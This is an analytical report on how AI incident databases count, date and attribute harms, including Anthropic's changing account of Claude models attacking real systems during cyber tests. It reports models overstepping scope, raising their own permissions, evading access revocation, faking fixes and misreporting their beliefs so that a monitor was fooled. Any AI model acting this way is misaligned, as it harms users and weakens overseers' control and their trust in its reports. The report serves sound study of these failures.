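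Other studies did measure agreement, often with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. In *Whose Risks Count?*, kappa between two coders was 0.86 to 0.92 for who provided the system, but 0.66 to 0.84 for who deployed it. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.71 for the type of failure in 874 records from the AI Incident Database. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* found acceptable agreement on the type of harm in a sample of 150 incidents, but only moderate agreement on how the system failed, so it treats its findings about failures as provisional. Coders seem to agree more easily on who built a system and what harm it did than on how the harm came about.

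*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database. In almost 45% of them, the same organisation or person was both developer and deployer, so naming that party doesn't show whether the fault lay in building the system or in running it. In another 9.4%, neither the developer nor the deployer was known, and four-fifths of those cases involved deepfakes.

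Companies' own explanations can supply missing information about who caused a harm, but companies have an interest in the answer. Richards and colleagues found that when developers or deployers responded through journalists or regulators, they often blamed a third party or the user. After an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer's spokesperson said customers could tailor the model to their own practice. That may be true, but it also shifts responsibility from the developer to the operator.

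Even impartial coders may assign causes differently as agents become more independent. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people to judge scenarios in which a user and an AI contributed to harm. Participants held the user more responsible when the user chose both the goal and the means, and held the AI more responsible when it chose the means. Some of that shift is reasonable, because an agent that picks its own methods contributes more to the result. But participants also held the user less responsible when the scenario included a developer, while holding the AI no less responsible. The participants were laypeople, but if trained coders react similarly, their judgement of a user could depend on whether a news article mentions the developer.

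### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In 2026 Anthropic changed its explanation, within six weeks, of incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error in the test environment, which an outside company called Irregular had built, left them connected.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that surrounds a model during a test. Anthropic argued that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of a simulation. But it did not excuse one model for carrying on after recognising that its target was real, and it said that the lengths another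 went to fell short of ideal behaviour.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, still blamed a failure of operational security, but added two problems with the models. The full assessment, published on 9 September, identified these as biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified their actions, and recklessness, meaning that they were willing to risk harm to finish the task. By then, Anthropic had found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed. Anthropic also conceded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

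The evidence for the new explanation came largely from experiments on the transcript of Claude Mythos 5, the model whose behaviour concerned Anthropic most. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in about 1% of its steps.

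Anthropic reran the altered transcript from just before the model committed to its attack. With stronger evidence that the target was real, the share of runs in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. So the explanation suggested in the July account, that the model mistakenly believed the target wasn't real, probably doesn't account for the attack by itself. When told bluntly that the target was live on the public internet, the model didn't take its original route, but in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

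But the experiments also support blaming how people set up the test. The model stopped 90% of the time when researchers reminded it, immediately before its next step, that only named systems were in scope. It stopped 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier, and never without a reminder. The original prompts hadn't set such limits. Anthropic had already said in July that a clear statement of scope would probably have prevented the models from going online at all, and in September it still believed that none of the incidents would have happened in isolated test environments.

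The connection, the prompt and the model's reasoning were therefore probably all but-for causes. The September assessment calls the configuration error the "proximate cause" and the misaligned behaviour a "second failure" that the error exposed.

Anthropic later tested different models in a simulated version of the scenario. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. The choice of model therefore made a difference, at least in the simulation. The rates are a poor guide to real use, because the testing software was set up to elicit bad behaviour and some models correctly concluded that they were in a simulation.

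Decisions made before the model's release can also be among the causes. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with tasks designed to teach it when to stop. It released the other version, partly because employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual level of misalignment, though it found no single root cause. An investigator who wanted to blame one party could choose the company that built the environment, the people who wrote the prompt, the model, or the managers who chose which version to release.

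This kind of behaviour doesn't seem to depend on the configuration error, since Mythos 5 also exceeded its scope in a test for which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately enabled internet access.

### The same events in a count

The rule for choosing a cause affects the count. The table shows how a coder who treats the test environment and the prompts as the operator's responsibility might classify the three incidents that both accounts cover.

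| Coding rule | Operator error | Model behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One cause, following the July account | 3 | 0 |
| One cause, the "proximate cause" in the September account | 3 | 0 |
| One cause, the misalignment on which the September account concentrates | 0 | 3 |
| Every cause named in September | 3 | 3 |

If a database recorded one cause in July and revised it in September, its count of model misbehavior could therefore rise by three without any new events. The developer and deployer fields might not change, because Anthropic built the models and ran the tests under both explanations.

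Coders relying on secondary sources would have found support for either classification. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, combines the two explanations by attributing the access to a malfunction of the AI systems "due to misconfiguration of test environments". News outlets interpreted the September assessment differently. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concluded that the industry's problem was poorly controlled testing rather than escaping models, whereas SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* emphasised the model's recklessness.

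Access to the transcripts wouldn't necessarily have prevented the disagreement. When Anthropic tested whether one of its automated monitors would have caught the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the claim in the model's written reasoning that the targets were simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A language model that sorts incidents by cause could make the same mistake if it accepts the agent's own explanation without checking it.

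### One cause or several

If each incident is recorded under a single cause, the shares add up to 100%, and a reader can easily see whether one kind of failure is becoming more common relative to the others. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing agents in companies, assigns each incident one primary code: a flaw that a well-designed agent would have avoided, a problem between agents, human oversight too weak to work, or an operational failure such as missing monitoring. But Anthropic's incidents fit at least two of these codes, and recording only one would leave out something that needed fixing.

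Recording several causes makes the most sense when different people can prevent the same harm. Li and colleagues give the example of lawyers who submit court filings containing facts that an AI has invented. The harm required both the invention and the lawyer's failure to check it, so a developer could prevent it by making the model more accurate, and a law firm could prevent it by checking every filing. Recording several causes also makes it easier to update a record when new evidence appears. A coder who had recorded the configuration error in July could have added a cause from the September findings without removing the first.

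Totals are harder to compare when an incident can have several causes, because the number of causes per incident depends on how finely a scheme divides them. Li and colleagues used four broad categories, with a combined total of 540 for 499 incidents, so few incidents can have causes in more than one category. Kumar and colleagues used ten overlapping categories of security risk to agents, and put 350 of the 451 records they classified in more than one. These figures don't show that agent failures have more causes than other AI incidents.

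Thorough investigation also increases the number of causes recorded. An incident known only from a short news article may have one recorded cause, while an incident with full logs may have four or five. If developers investigate more of their incidents in depth, the share with a recorded model failure could rise even if the models stay the same.

A database could limit the effect of attribution errors by recording what evidence supports each cause and which cause was closest to the harm. Analysts could then compare only incidents with similar evidence, and check whether a trend in model misbehaviour remains when they count only incidents where the model was the closest cause. This isn't possible for most existing records, because the news reports they are based on don't contain the necessary evidence.

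## Counts from news reports: the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor both rely mainly on news reports, but their totals differ widely. In spring 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, the database held 1,460 incidents, while the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Much of the gap, and much of the uncertainty about their trends, comes from how each turns articles into entries.

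### How the AI Incident Database makes a record

The erased D: drive is Incident 1433 in the AI Incident Database. The record dates the event to 27 November 2025, but *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists it among the records added between February and April 2026.

A record usually starts with a news article sent in by a reader. The article becomes a report, and an editor decides whether the event is new. Atherton and McGregor, whose guide for editors reached its second version in October 2026, advise first searching the existing records for names, places and distinctive phrases. If the deleted drive is already recorded, the editor adds the new article to the same record, along with any later lawsuit, apology or investigation. A new event gets its own number. The editor then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and fills in fields for the developer, the deployer,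 the harmed parties and the systems involved.

The guide ranks six possible dates for a record. Editors should use the day of the harmful event if they can, then the first harm in an ongoing episode, then the first event in a series. If they can't establish any of these, they use the date of a lawsuit or investigation, then the first public report of the harm, and finally the publication date of their main source. The last three dates usually come after the event, so poorly documented cases tend to be counted in a later year than the one they happened in.

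Records also differ in how much harm they cover. Two patients allegedly had strokes after sinus operations that used the same navigation system, one in 2022 and one in 2023. The cases look like variants of one incident, but each has its own incident number. A single record covers the more than 8,000 users whom Discord's automated moderation system reportedly banned by mistake.

Under the October guide, editors may create one record for a whole campaign, such as a fraud operation, and more records for events within it that are useful to look up separately. Atherton and McGregor warn against creating a record for every post or victim. The same operation could still count once or several times, depending on how well journalists documented its parts.

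### How the OECD's monitor makes an entry

The deleted drive also reached the OECD's monitor, as one of the nearly 700 cases in the study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues. Newspapers covered the study in March 2026, and the monitor recorded that coverage as a single incident, titled *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm*.

The monitor gets its news from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those that seem to cover the same happening. About 1,000 groups a day carry AI-related tags. On its method page, the OECD describes what happens to them:

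1. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each group and discards those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards.
2. A larger model, GPT-4o, labels the remaining groups as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The same models label each article separately, and the group takes the most common label.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and adds details such as the type of harm, using three articles from highly ranked outlets.
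5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new group belongs with any of them.

The entry on the study lists 15 articles, of which the models labelled 14 as describing an incident. The other, from a site called The Cool Down, was labelled as describing a hazard because the model found no report of direct harm in it. The study was classified as an incident because that was the majority label.

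A vote among articles is only a modest safeguard, because the articles aren't independent. Two of the 15 have the same Greek headline, and all 15 cover the same study. The OECD says it uses "reputable international news outlets", but the list also includes a post on Democratic Underground, a political forum, and an article from End Time Headlines. More importantly, none of the five steps checks how many events an article describes, so composite narratives such as this one can be counted as single incidents.

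Atherton and McGregor say that a study reporting a pattern without identifying particular events should be recorded in the AI Incident Database as an issue and not counted as an incident. Cases that editors can identify may get their own records, as the case of the deleted drive did.

The models' labels can also conflict with their own summaries. In November 2026 the monitor's summary of a warning by Hyderabad's police commissioner described hackers using AI agents, "resulting in significant financial fraud". But the monitor counted the entry as a hazard, explaining that no actual harm had occurred.

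### Old events under new dates

According to the OECD, articles that appear after the monitor's four-day window are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". The comparison with existing summaries should catch some of these duplicates, but it clearly misses many.

On 10 November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed an incident about Australia's decision to create an AI regulator. The harm behind the entry had occurred in June, when an OpenAI agent breached a health department website. A monthly count would therefore include the June breach in November's total. If the monitor had already recorded the breach, it would be counted twice.

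Duplicate entries can appear even on the same day. On 1 December the OECD listed an AI-assisted attack on Canadian government networks. A second entry with the same date combined what seems to be the same attack with an unrelated test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 models broke into a simulated network in the UK.

The AI Incident Database has no such time limit, so an editor can add an article to the original record even if it appears a year later. The editor has to find that record, but having no limit should make the database's count much less sensitive to news coverage of lawsuits and anniversaries.

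### Why the totals are so far apart

On 2 December 2026 the monitor listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards, roughly 600 more than on 12 November, or about 30 a day. The OECD's method page gives both 10 and 30 as the daily average, and the listings fit the higher figure. The AI Incident Database grows much more slowly. Atherton reports 148 records for May to July, fewer than two a day, which brought the numbering to Incident 1618.

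Hazards explain part of the gap, since they made up more than a third of the monitor's spring total. Without them, the monitor still had six times as many incidents as the database. An automatic search can cover far more news than the database's contributors and editors can.

The monitor also includes stories that the database would probably reject. Its list on 2 December had 17 entries dated 1 December, six of which were hazards. One hazard was a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI could cause asset prices to collapse, and another was a plan to put a data centre into orbit. The incidents included the loss of American farmland to data centres. Atherton and McGregor normally exclude forecasts and require the AI system itself to have helped cause the harm. A data centre probably doesn't meet that requirement, because it is a building that houses AI hardware.

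Filtering so much news also makes the total sensitive to small errors. If the models wrongly accepted 1% of the roughly 1,000 groups they examine each day, they would add about 10 false entries, a third of the entries added daily. False entries would also increase with the amount of AI news, even if AI caused no additional harm.

### The same search in both databases

Mengesha and colleagues also ran their search for US self-harm cases involving chatbots on the AI Incident Database, and the results show how much these differences matter. They used a language model to find matching entries, then checked the matches by hand. The second and fourth rows of the table include only individual cases.

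| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database, all matches | 2 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database, individual cases | 2 | 6 |
| OECD monitor, all matches | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor, individual cases without duplicates | 1 | 3 |

Of the database's 12 matches for 2025, six concerned individual people, three were safety tests in which chatbots had given harmful responses, and three were composite narratives. Most of the OECD monitor's 77 matches were reports of physical self-harm or of the lawsuits that followed, or composite narratives about how chatbots respond to people in distress.

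Raw matches rose sixfold in one source and almost tenfold in the other, while individual cases rose threefold in both, from one to three in the monitor and from two to six in the database. This agreement is weak evidence of a real increase, because the numbers are tiny and the two sources probably share some cases. If the cases were independent and equally likely to fall in either year, at least three of the monitor's four would fall in 2025 about 31% of the time, and at least six of the database's eight would about 14% of the time.

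The monitor had about ten times as many entries but yielded half as many individual cases. The searches differed, though, because the OECD doesn't offer a bulk download. Mengesha and colleagues had to use the website's filters and download up to 100 results at a time, so they may have missed cases that the monitor had labelled differently.

Counting instances of harm instead of records shows a much larger increase. The language model estimated that the database's 12 records for 2025 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances, compared with two instances in 2024. Almost all of the increase came from two composite narratives, one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts and the other about chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm. Depending on the counting method, an analyst could report a threefold, sixfold or several-thousandfold rise from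 the same database.

The figures for 2025 may also keep growing, because incidents can be added more than a year after they happen. Between May and July 2026, the AI Incident Database added the case of a California man who attempted suicide in March 2025 after GPT-4o allegedly reinforced his delusions.

### What moves the OECD's count

Until November 2024, the OECD used older machine-learning techniques to select and classify news. Comparisons between 2024 and 2025, including the one showing a rise from 8 to 77 self-harm matches, therefore mix results from the old and new methods, unless the OECD had already reclassified the relevant entries.

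The OECD says it is reclassifying its older entries with the new method, but in December 2026 its page still listed this work as under way, without saying how much remained. At least one older entry, *AI-Generated Fake IDs Bypass Crypto Exchange KYC Checks, OKX Says Industry-Wide Issue*, seems to have kept its original form. Its title is a news headline, and the field that should explain its label repeats the article's text. This is weak evidence, because the OECD might have checked the label without rewriting the text. Anyone comparing counts from before and after November 2024 would still need to know which entries the new models had checked.

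The method may have changed again since then. The OECD's page describes three labels: incident, hazard and unrelated. But explanations attached to entries in March 2026 also include the label "Complementary Information", for updates and responses to earlier events, and by November they include "Beneficial Use". Labelling updates separately should reduce duplicate incidents, which could lower the count even if just as many incidents occurred. The page doesn't give the date when the models began using either label.

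### What moves the AI Incident Database's count

The AI Incident Database depends on a small group of people. By spring 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them (4,932) from 123 named contributors and the rest from an unknown number of anonymous ones. The named contributors averaged 40 submissions each, though some presumably sent far more, so the count could change noticeably if a few active people started or stopped. Mengesha and colleagues learned from the database's correspondence with contributors that most submit articles they happen to read, while some search actively or use keyword alerts.

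The time available to editors probably matters too. These are the numbers of new records in four successive periods, from Atherton's roundups for August to October 2025, November 2025 to January 2026 and the two periods that followed:

| Period of entry | Incident numbers | New records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August–October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 |
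| February–April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 |
| May–July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 |

The first three figures are very similar. That could be a coincidence, but we would also expect it if the number of records depended more on how many cases the editors could process than on how many occurred.

The number of records added in a period is a poor measure of how many events happened in it. Of the 109 records added from February to April, 45 were for events in those three months. Of the rest, 17 events happened in January 2026, 33 in 2025 and 14 in earlier years, going back to a gambling case from July 2017. The batch therefore added 33 events to the total for 2025 and 10 to the total for 2024.

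When incidents are entered late, a chart by date of event could understate growth because the latest year is still incomplete. Charting them by date of entry can exaggerate growth instead, because a backlog of old events can look like a new surge.

Changes in categories can also create an apparent trend. Atherton's roundup for February to April put seven records in a group for failures of agents and software workflows, and five in a separate group for cybersecurity and malicious automation. The next roundup had one group, with 11 records, that covered agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Comparing the two groups with "agentic" in their names gives an increase from 7 to 11, but combining the first roundup's two groups gives a small fall, from 12 to 11. Neither comparison shows much about the trend, because Atherton says several notable agent cases from late July missed the cutoff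 and that the groups don't measure how often harm occurred.

The October guide may soon create a similar problem. It expands the database's vocabulary for AI agents and limits the agent label to cases with evidence that a system carried out consequential actions in several steps. Access to tools isn't enough, and neither is a company calling its product an agent. But editors who revise an older record for some other reason don't have to research which systems were involved. If editors apply the label consistently to new cases and only sometimes to old ones, the number of agent incidents will seem to jump in late 2026. The stricter definition could partly offset this by excluding cases that would previously have received the label.

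Even tidying up names can change the figures. If editors discover that two entries refer to the same company, they merge them and assign the incidents of both to the remaining entry. Atherton and McGregor therefore advise researchers to record the date they downloaded the data.

### The published trends

Booth reports 50% annual growth from 2022 to 2024, based on the AI Incident Database. The database's count for 2025 had passed its 2024 total by October. The growth rate depends heavily on starting in 2022. RockCyber, a security firm, cites an analysis of the database that attributed a dip that year to limited collection rather than fewer incidents.

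Stanford's AI Index reports 233 incidents for 2024. If that total belongs to the same series, growth of 50% a year implies about 104 incidents in 2022. If, for example, normal collection would have found 150 in 2022, growth would have been about 25% a year, half the published rate. The number of incidents missed in 2022 is unknown, but it doesn't affect the further increase in 2025.

The total is also of little use for tracking failures of AI agents. In the records added from February to April 2026, the largest group was scams and consumer fraud using synthetic media, with 22 records, followed by political misinformation and influence operations, with 16. Seven records were agent and workflow failures, and doubling them would have enlarged the batch by only 6%. A rising total can also hide trends that go in opposite directions. Booth reports an eightfold rise in malicious use, while some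 categories of incident fell in 2025.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker tries to separate such trends by sorting the AI Incident Database's records into categories. It uses a language model, which can classify far more incidents than human coders could. The model records a short justification for each decision, which helps researchers find mistakes, but it still misclassifies some incidents, according to a post on the database's website. If the mistakes stay similar over time, they may not distort the trend much, but it is hard to be sure they will stay similar when a new kind of system, such as a coding agent, starts to appear in the records.

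Human classification covers fewer incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that 214 incidents had been classified under a CSET taxonomy that distinguishes tangible from intangible harm, and harm that has happened from harm that might. The paper presents the taxonomy to illustrate what annotation can do. The 214 cases are suitable for that purpose, but they can't show whether the harms in a database with over 1,600 incident numbers are becoming more severe.

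The OECD has been more cautious about its own data. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes are getting a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and some intermittent attention. The paper describes these patterns as changes in visibility, which is what shares of coverage can measure. The shares add up to 100%, so a scandal about deepfakes could reduce health's share even if AI caused just as much harm to patients as before.

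### A lower bound and an early signal

Mengesha and colleagues defend the databases as a lower bound on harm. They argue that most AI harm goes unreported, so the true total probably exceeds even a count that includes some events twice. This argument is convincing for common, private harms. They estimate that chatbots gave about 4 million bad responses about self-harm in 2025, and both 77 entries and 3 cases are negligible next to that number.

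The argument is weaker for rare events that attract a lot of coverage. Journalists may report nearly every fatal robotaxi crash, and if a monitor counts the crash, the investigation and the lawsuit separately, its total could easily exceed the real number. The AI Incident Database also records allegations, some of which may be false. Under its guide, editors should reclassify or remove an incident if the evidence that AI was involved is discredited, but they can do so only after someone finds the mistake.

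A lower bound doesn't establish a trend either. Mengesha and colleagues accept that, at current levels of reporting, their lower bounds usually have little effect on whether they classify a harm as growing or shrinking.

The databases are more useful for showing early on that a certain kind of failure exists. Within five months of the erased D: drive, according to records that Atherton lists, a Claude Code agent deleted DataTalks.Club's production database and its snapshots. Claude Cowork deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos while organising a desktop. An agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the production database of another company, PocketOS, during a task that concerned only a test environment. These cases can't show how often agents wrongly delete data, but they are similar enough, across several products, that a developer could reasonably restrict deletion or put backups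 out of an agent's reach before knowing how common the problem is.

Atherton and McGregor similarly advise researchers that their database is strongest as "a map of documented events" and weakest as a statistical census. They warn against using incident counts to compare the safety of systems without a defensible measure of exposure. They also point out that a product can keep its name while its technology changes, so two records about the same chatbot, four years apart, may concern systems with little in common.

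## Cases gathered from user posts and by outside evaluators

The user posts that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected from X and the cases in METR's catalogue usually give more detail about what an agent did than news articles do, but neither dataset can show how often agents misbehave. Even so, some of the most widely quoted figures on agent misbehavior come from the X collection.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

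Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected user posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026, with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. They wanted evidence from ordinary use because laboratory tests of scheming often use artificial scenarios, and a model may detect the test and behave differently.

To match, a post had to mention AI, contain either a word associated with scheming or an expression of alarm, and include an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. The researchers used over 1,000 keywords, most of them variations on 175 basic terms. Some were fairly specific, such as "sandbag" and "without permission", but others were common words such as "problem", "plan" and "feedback". The expressions of alarm included "yikes" and a skull emoji. The word "agentic" was on both the list of AI terms and the list of scheming terms, so any post that contained it and an image would apparently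 have matched.

| Stage | Number left |
| --- | --- |
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removal of duplicates | 698 |

A cheap language model did the first screening. It was instructed to keep borderline posts, but it still removed 94.6% of all posts. The paper's abstract loosely calls the remaining 183,420 posts "transcripts", though many presumably contained only a claim, a joke or an image with no conversation in it.

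A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post and its images, and scored the strength and credibility of the evidence from 0 to 9. A post that makes a claim without any evidence gets a 2. A 4 means that the behaviour is unusual and has some evidence behind it, but an innocent explanation is still plausible. Posts need at least a 5 to be included. A 5 means that scheming-related behaviour is a more plausible explanation than a mundane error, though the evidence may be partial, the behaviour minor or the post's credibility in some doubt. An 8 requires behaviour that is more severe, more clearly strategic, or both misaligned and covert.

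Of the 698 incidents, 516, or about three-quarters, scored exactly 5, the threshold for being counted. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. Raising the threshold to 6 would leave 182 incidents, and raising it to 7 would leave 30. The paper gives these scores only for the whole period, so readers can't check whether the best-documented cases increased as quickly as the rest.

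To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement with each other was 0.70 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Opus 4.6's agreement with the experts' consensus was slightly higher, at 0.77. Averaging its scores with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 didn't improve that agreement.

Opus 4.6 performed well on the posts the researchers chose, but a sample of 52 is too small to reveal a low error rate, which still matters when a model reads 183,420 posts. If it wrongly gave a 5 to one irrelevant post in 500, about 370 of the 895 reports that reached the threshold would be false. The model also didn't always follow its instructions. It was supposed to give a zero to any post without a transcript, but it accepted a post about an agent that had published malicious software packages, even though the evidence was an email exchange.

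### When many posts describe one event

An agent running on OpenClaw, open-source software for personal AI agents, deleted or archived hundreds of emails from its user's inbox while ignoring repeated commands to stop. The story went viral, and 112 of the 895 qualifying posts were about it. If duplicates had not been removed, this one event would have made up an eighth of the count.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues first used software to group posts with similarly worded summaries, which reduced the 895 posts to 809 groups. The software then merged groups that named the same product and the same type of action, such as Claude deleting data, if the posts were no more than 60 days apart and their wording overlapped at least slightly. That left 690 groups. A manual review of the groups with three or more posts then raised the total to 698. The paper lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the software used for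 "manual review", so a model seems to have done at least part of the review.

The review corrected some obvious mistakes. For example, the software had merged six cases of Claude deleting different users' data, and the reviewers separated them. But they also split five posts about Replit, a coding platform, into five incidents. According to the paper's descriptions, two of those posts were about the deletion of one production database, two were about one wiped codebase, and the fifth was a round-up of failures by several companies' agents. The database deletion also seems to be one that Fortune reported in July 2025, three months before the collection period began.

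A few surplus incidents hardly affect a total of 698, and undercounting may offset them. The reviewers didn't check groups of two posts, some of which may combine different events. Still, late reports and composite narratives can evidently inflate a count based on user posts, as they do in the news databases.

### Why 698 in 183,420 is not a prevalence

Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives about 0.4%, but this is not the share of AI conversations that involve scheming, because the researchers selected the posts by keyword. People also rarely post screenshots of an agent following its instructions, and the first screening would probably have removed such posts.

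The percentage also depends on the choice of keywords. If the researchers had added the word "annoying" to their list, and another 183,420 irrelevant posts had passed the first screening, the share would have halved without any change in how AI systems behaved. Another problem is that the percentage divides 698 events by 183,420 posts. Comparing posts with posts gives 895 in 183,420, or about 0.5%, which is the share of a particular set of complaints and comments that came with fairly convincing evidence.

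Calculating prevalence would require the total number of tasks, including those that went well. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't provide the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but didn't.

### The fivefold rise

The first 32 days of the collection contain 65 incidents, or about two a day. The last 32 days contain 319, 4.9 times as many, or about ten a day.

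Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested whether ordinary variation between days could explain the difference. One of their tests, the Mann–Whitney test, compares every day in one period with every day in the other. The later day had more incidents in about 1,017 of the 1,024 pairs, counting ties as half. If the two periods had been alike, the probability of such a lopsided result would have been about 5 in a trillion. So the number of qualifying incidents on X did rise, though the test doesn't show why.

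The researchers therefore compared the rise with the growth in discussion on the same platform. Posts that passed the first screening increased 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449. Posts that combined a mention of AI with a negative reaction increased about 1.3-fold.

They also modelled the daily counts over the whole period. Without any controls, incidents grew by about 47% a month. After controlling for both measures of discussion, growth was still clearly positive, but the reported coefficient implies a rate of roughly 27% a month. Daily counts varied more than a simple model of chance allows, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a model that permits extra variation. The p-value rose from below one in a billion to 0.006, which is still reasonably strong evidence of growth beyond what the rise in discussion explains, but much weaker than the first p-value suggests.

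The comparison helps rule out some explanations. If X had gained users, people had become more inclined to complain about AI in general, or the search had returned more posts, discussion should have risen about as fast as incidents. False positives are also an unlikely explanation. If Opus 4.6 misjudged a constant share of the posts it read, false incidents would have risen only about 1.7-fold, which would have made the real increase look smaller than it was.

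But the volume of discussion is a poor measure of how much people use agents, because much of it is probably about other things. Suppose that in October, 30,000 of the screened posts are about chatbots and general worries, 1,000 are about agents, and one agent post in 20 qualifies as an incident. By March, agents behave exactly as they did before, but people use them five times as much and post about them five times as often, while the other posts have increased by half. Screened posts have then increased 1.6-fold, from 31,000 to 50,000, while incidents have increased fivefold, from 50 to 250.

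This could easily have happened between October and March. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that OpenClaw came out in November 2025 and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released more agentic models during the period.

The people using agents may also have changed, which could help explain why the share of posts scoring at least 5 tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%. The score measures the quality of the evidence. A programmer using a coding agent is used to reading logs and can post the exact command that deleted a folder, while someone annoyed with a chatbot might post only that it lied. An influx of programmers would therefore increase the share of high-scoring posts even if agents were no worse.

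Viral stories may also have changed what people post. The deleted emails attracted attention during the final month of collection, and this may have led some users to check their own agents more carefully and report what they found. Removing duplicates wouldn't correct for this, because the reports would describe real, separate incidents.

### What a screenshot leaves out

Some of the evidence consists of links to conversations hosted by the chatbot companies, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider these links impossible to fake. Screenshots are easier to doctor or crop. If a user tells an agent to be ruthless about freeing up disk space and then posts only the part where it deletes their files, the agent will look disobedient.

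To limit this problem, the researchers instructed Opus 4.6 to mark down promotional posts, memes and cases where the user had deliberately provoked the behaviour, and to choose the lower score when either of two seemed justified. They also compare their method to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which lets patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Individual reports may be inaccurate, but a cluster of similar ones can justify an investigation.

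These answers are reasonable for finding new kinds of failure but less reassuring for counting incidents, because the scoring model mostly rates what is visible in the post. Crude fakes should score badly, but a careful fake would look like excellent evidence.

Even a complete and genuine log may not show why an agent did something. In one case, a user asked an agent running on the Chinese model Kimi to start Claude Opus. The agent failed to do so, then pretended to be Opus for seven hours. In another, the chatbot Grok spent months telling a user about review queues and ticket numbers that didn't exist. An agent called CofounderGPT faked data to make a bug look fixed, and said it did this "so you'd stop being angry".

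That explanation could be true, but a chatbot accused of lying may well agree and offer a motive regardless of what caused its behaviour. Several of the paper's examples include confessions made after the user confronted the AI. Anthropic had full transcripts of the hacking tests, but at first it still relied too heavily on Claude's account of what it believed during them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues urge similar caution about cases that rest mainly on a model's written reasoning.

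They also say that the line between being bad at following instructions and pursuing different goals is "inherently blurred", and that the more severe harms are hard to attribute to scheming. Claude Code deleted a whole production system containing two and a half years of students' submissions. Someone manipulated an agent managing a cryptocurrency fund into sending them about $270,000 in tokens. An internal coding agent at Amazon caused a 13-hour outage. Poor understanding or poor judgement could explain all three. The most severe case in the collection comes from a lawsuit, reported by Reuters, that links an OpenAI chatbot to a murder-suicide. The researchers doubt that the chatbot understood what it was doing wrong.

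The cases that caused the most damage may therefore be among the weakest examples of scheming, so a rise in scheming-related incidents doesn't imply a similar rise in serious harm.

The collection is much stronger evidence that certain behaviours happen outside laboratories. OpenAI's coding agent Codex noted in its reasoning that it had read-only access, then raised its own permissions and wrote a file anyway. A Gemini agent restricted to making plans started a second agent that could carry them out. After an operator revoked another agent's access to the chat service Discord, it took over a different agent's account and kept posting. Some reports may be wrong, but several independent users of different companies' products describe agents getting around restrictions in similar ways. Developers could start testing for this behaviour without knowing how often it occurs.

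### The count after March

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has continued the work through its Loss of Control Observatory. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the observatory's August update, gives 306 incidents for July 2026, almost double the 158 in June, and a total of 1,664 by 9 August.

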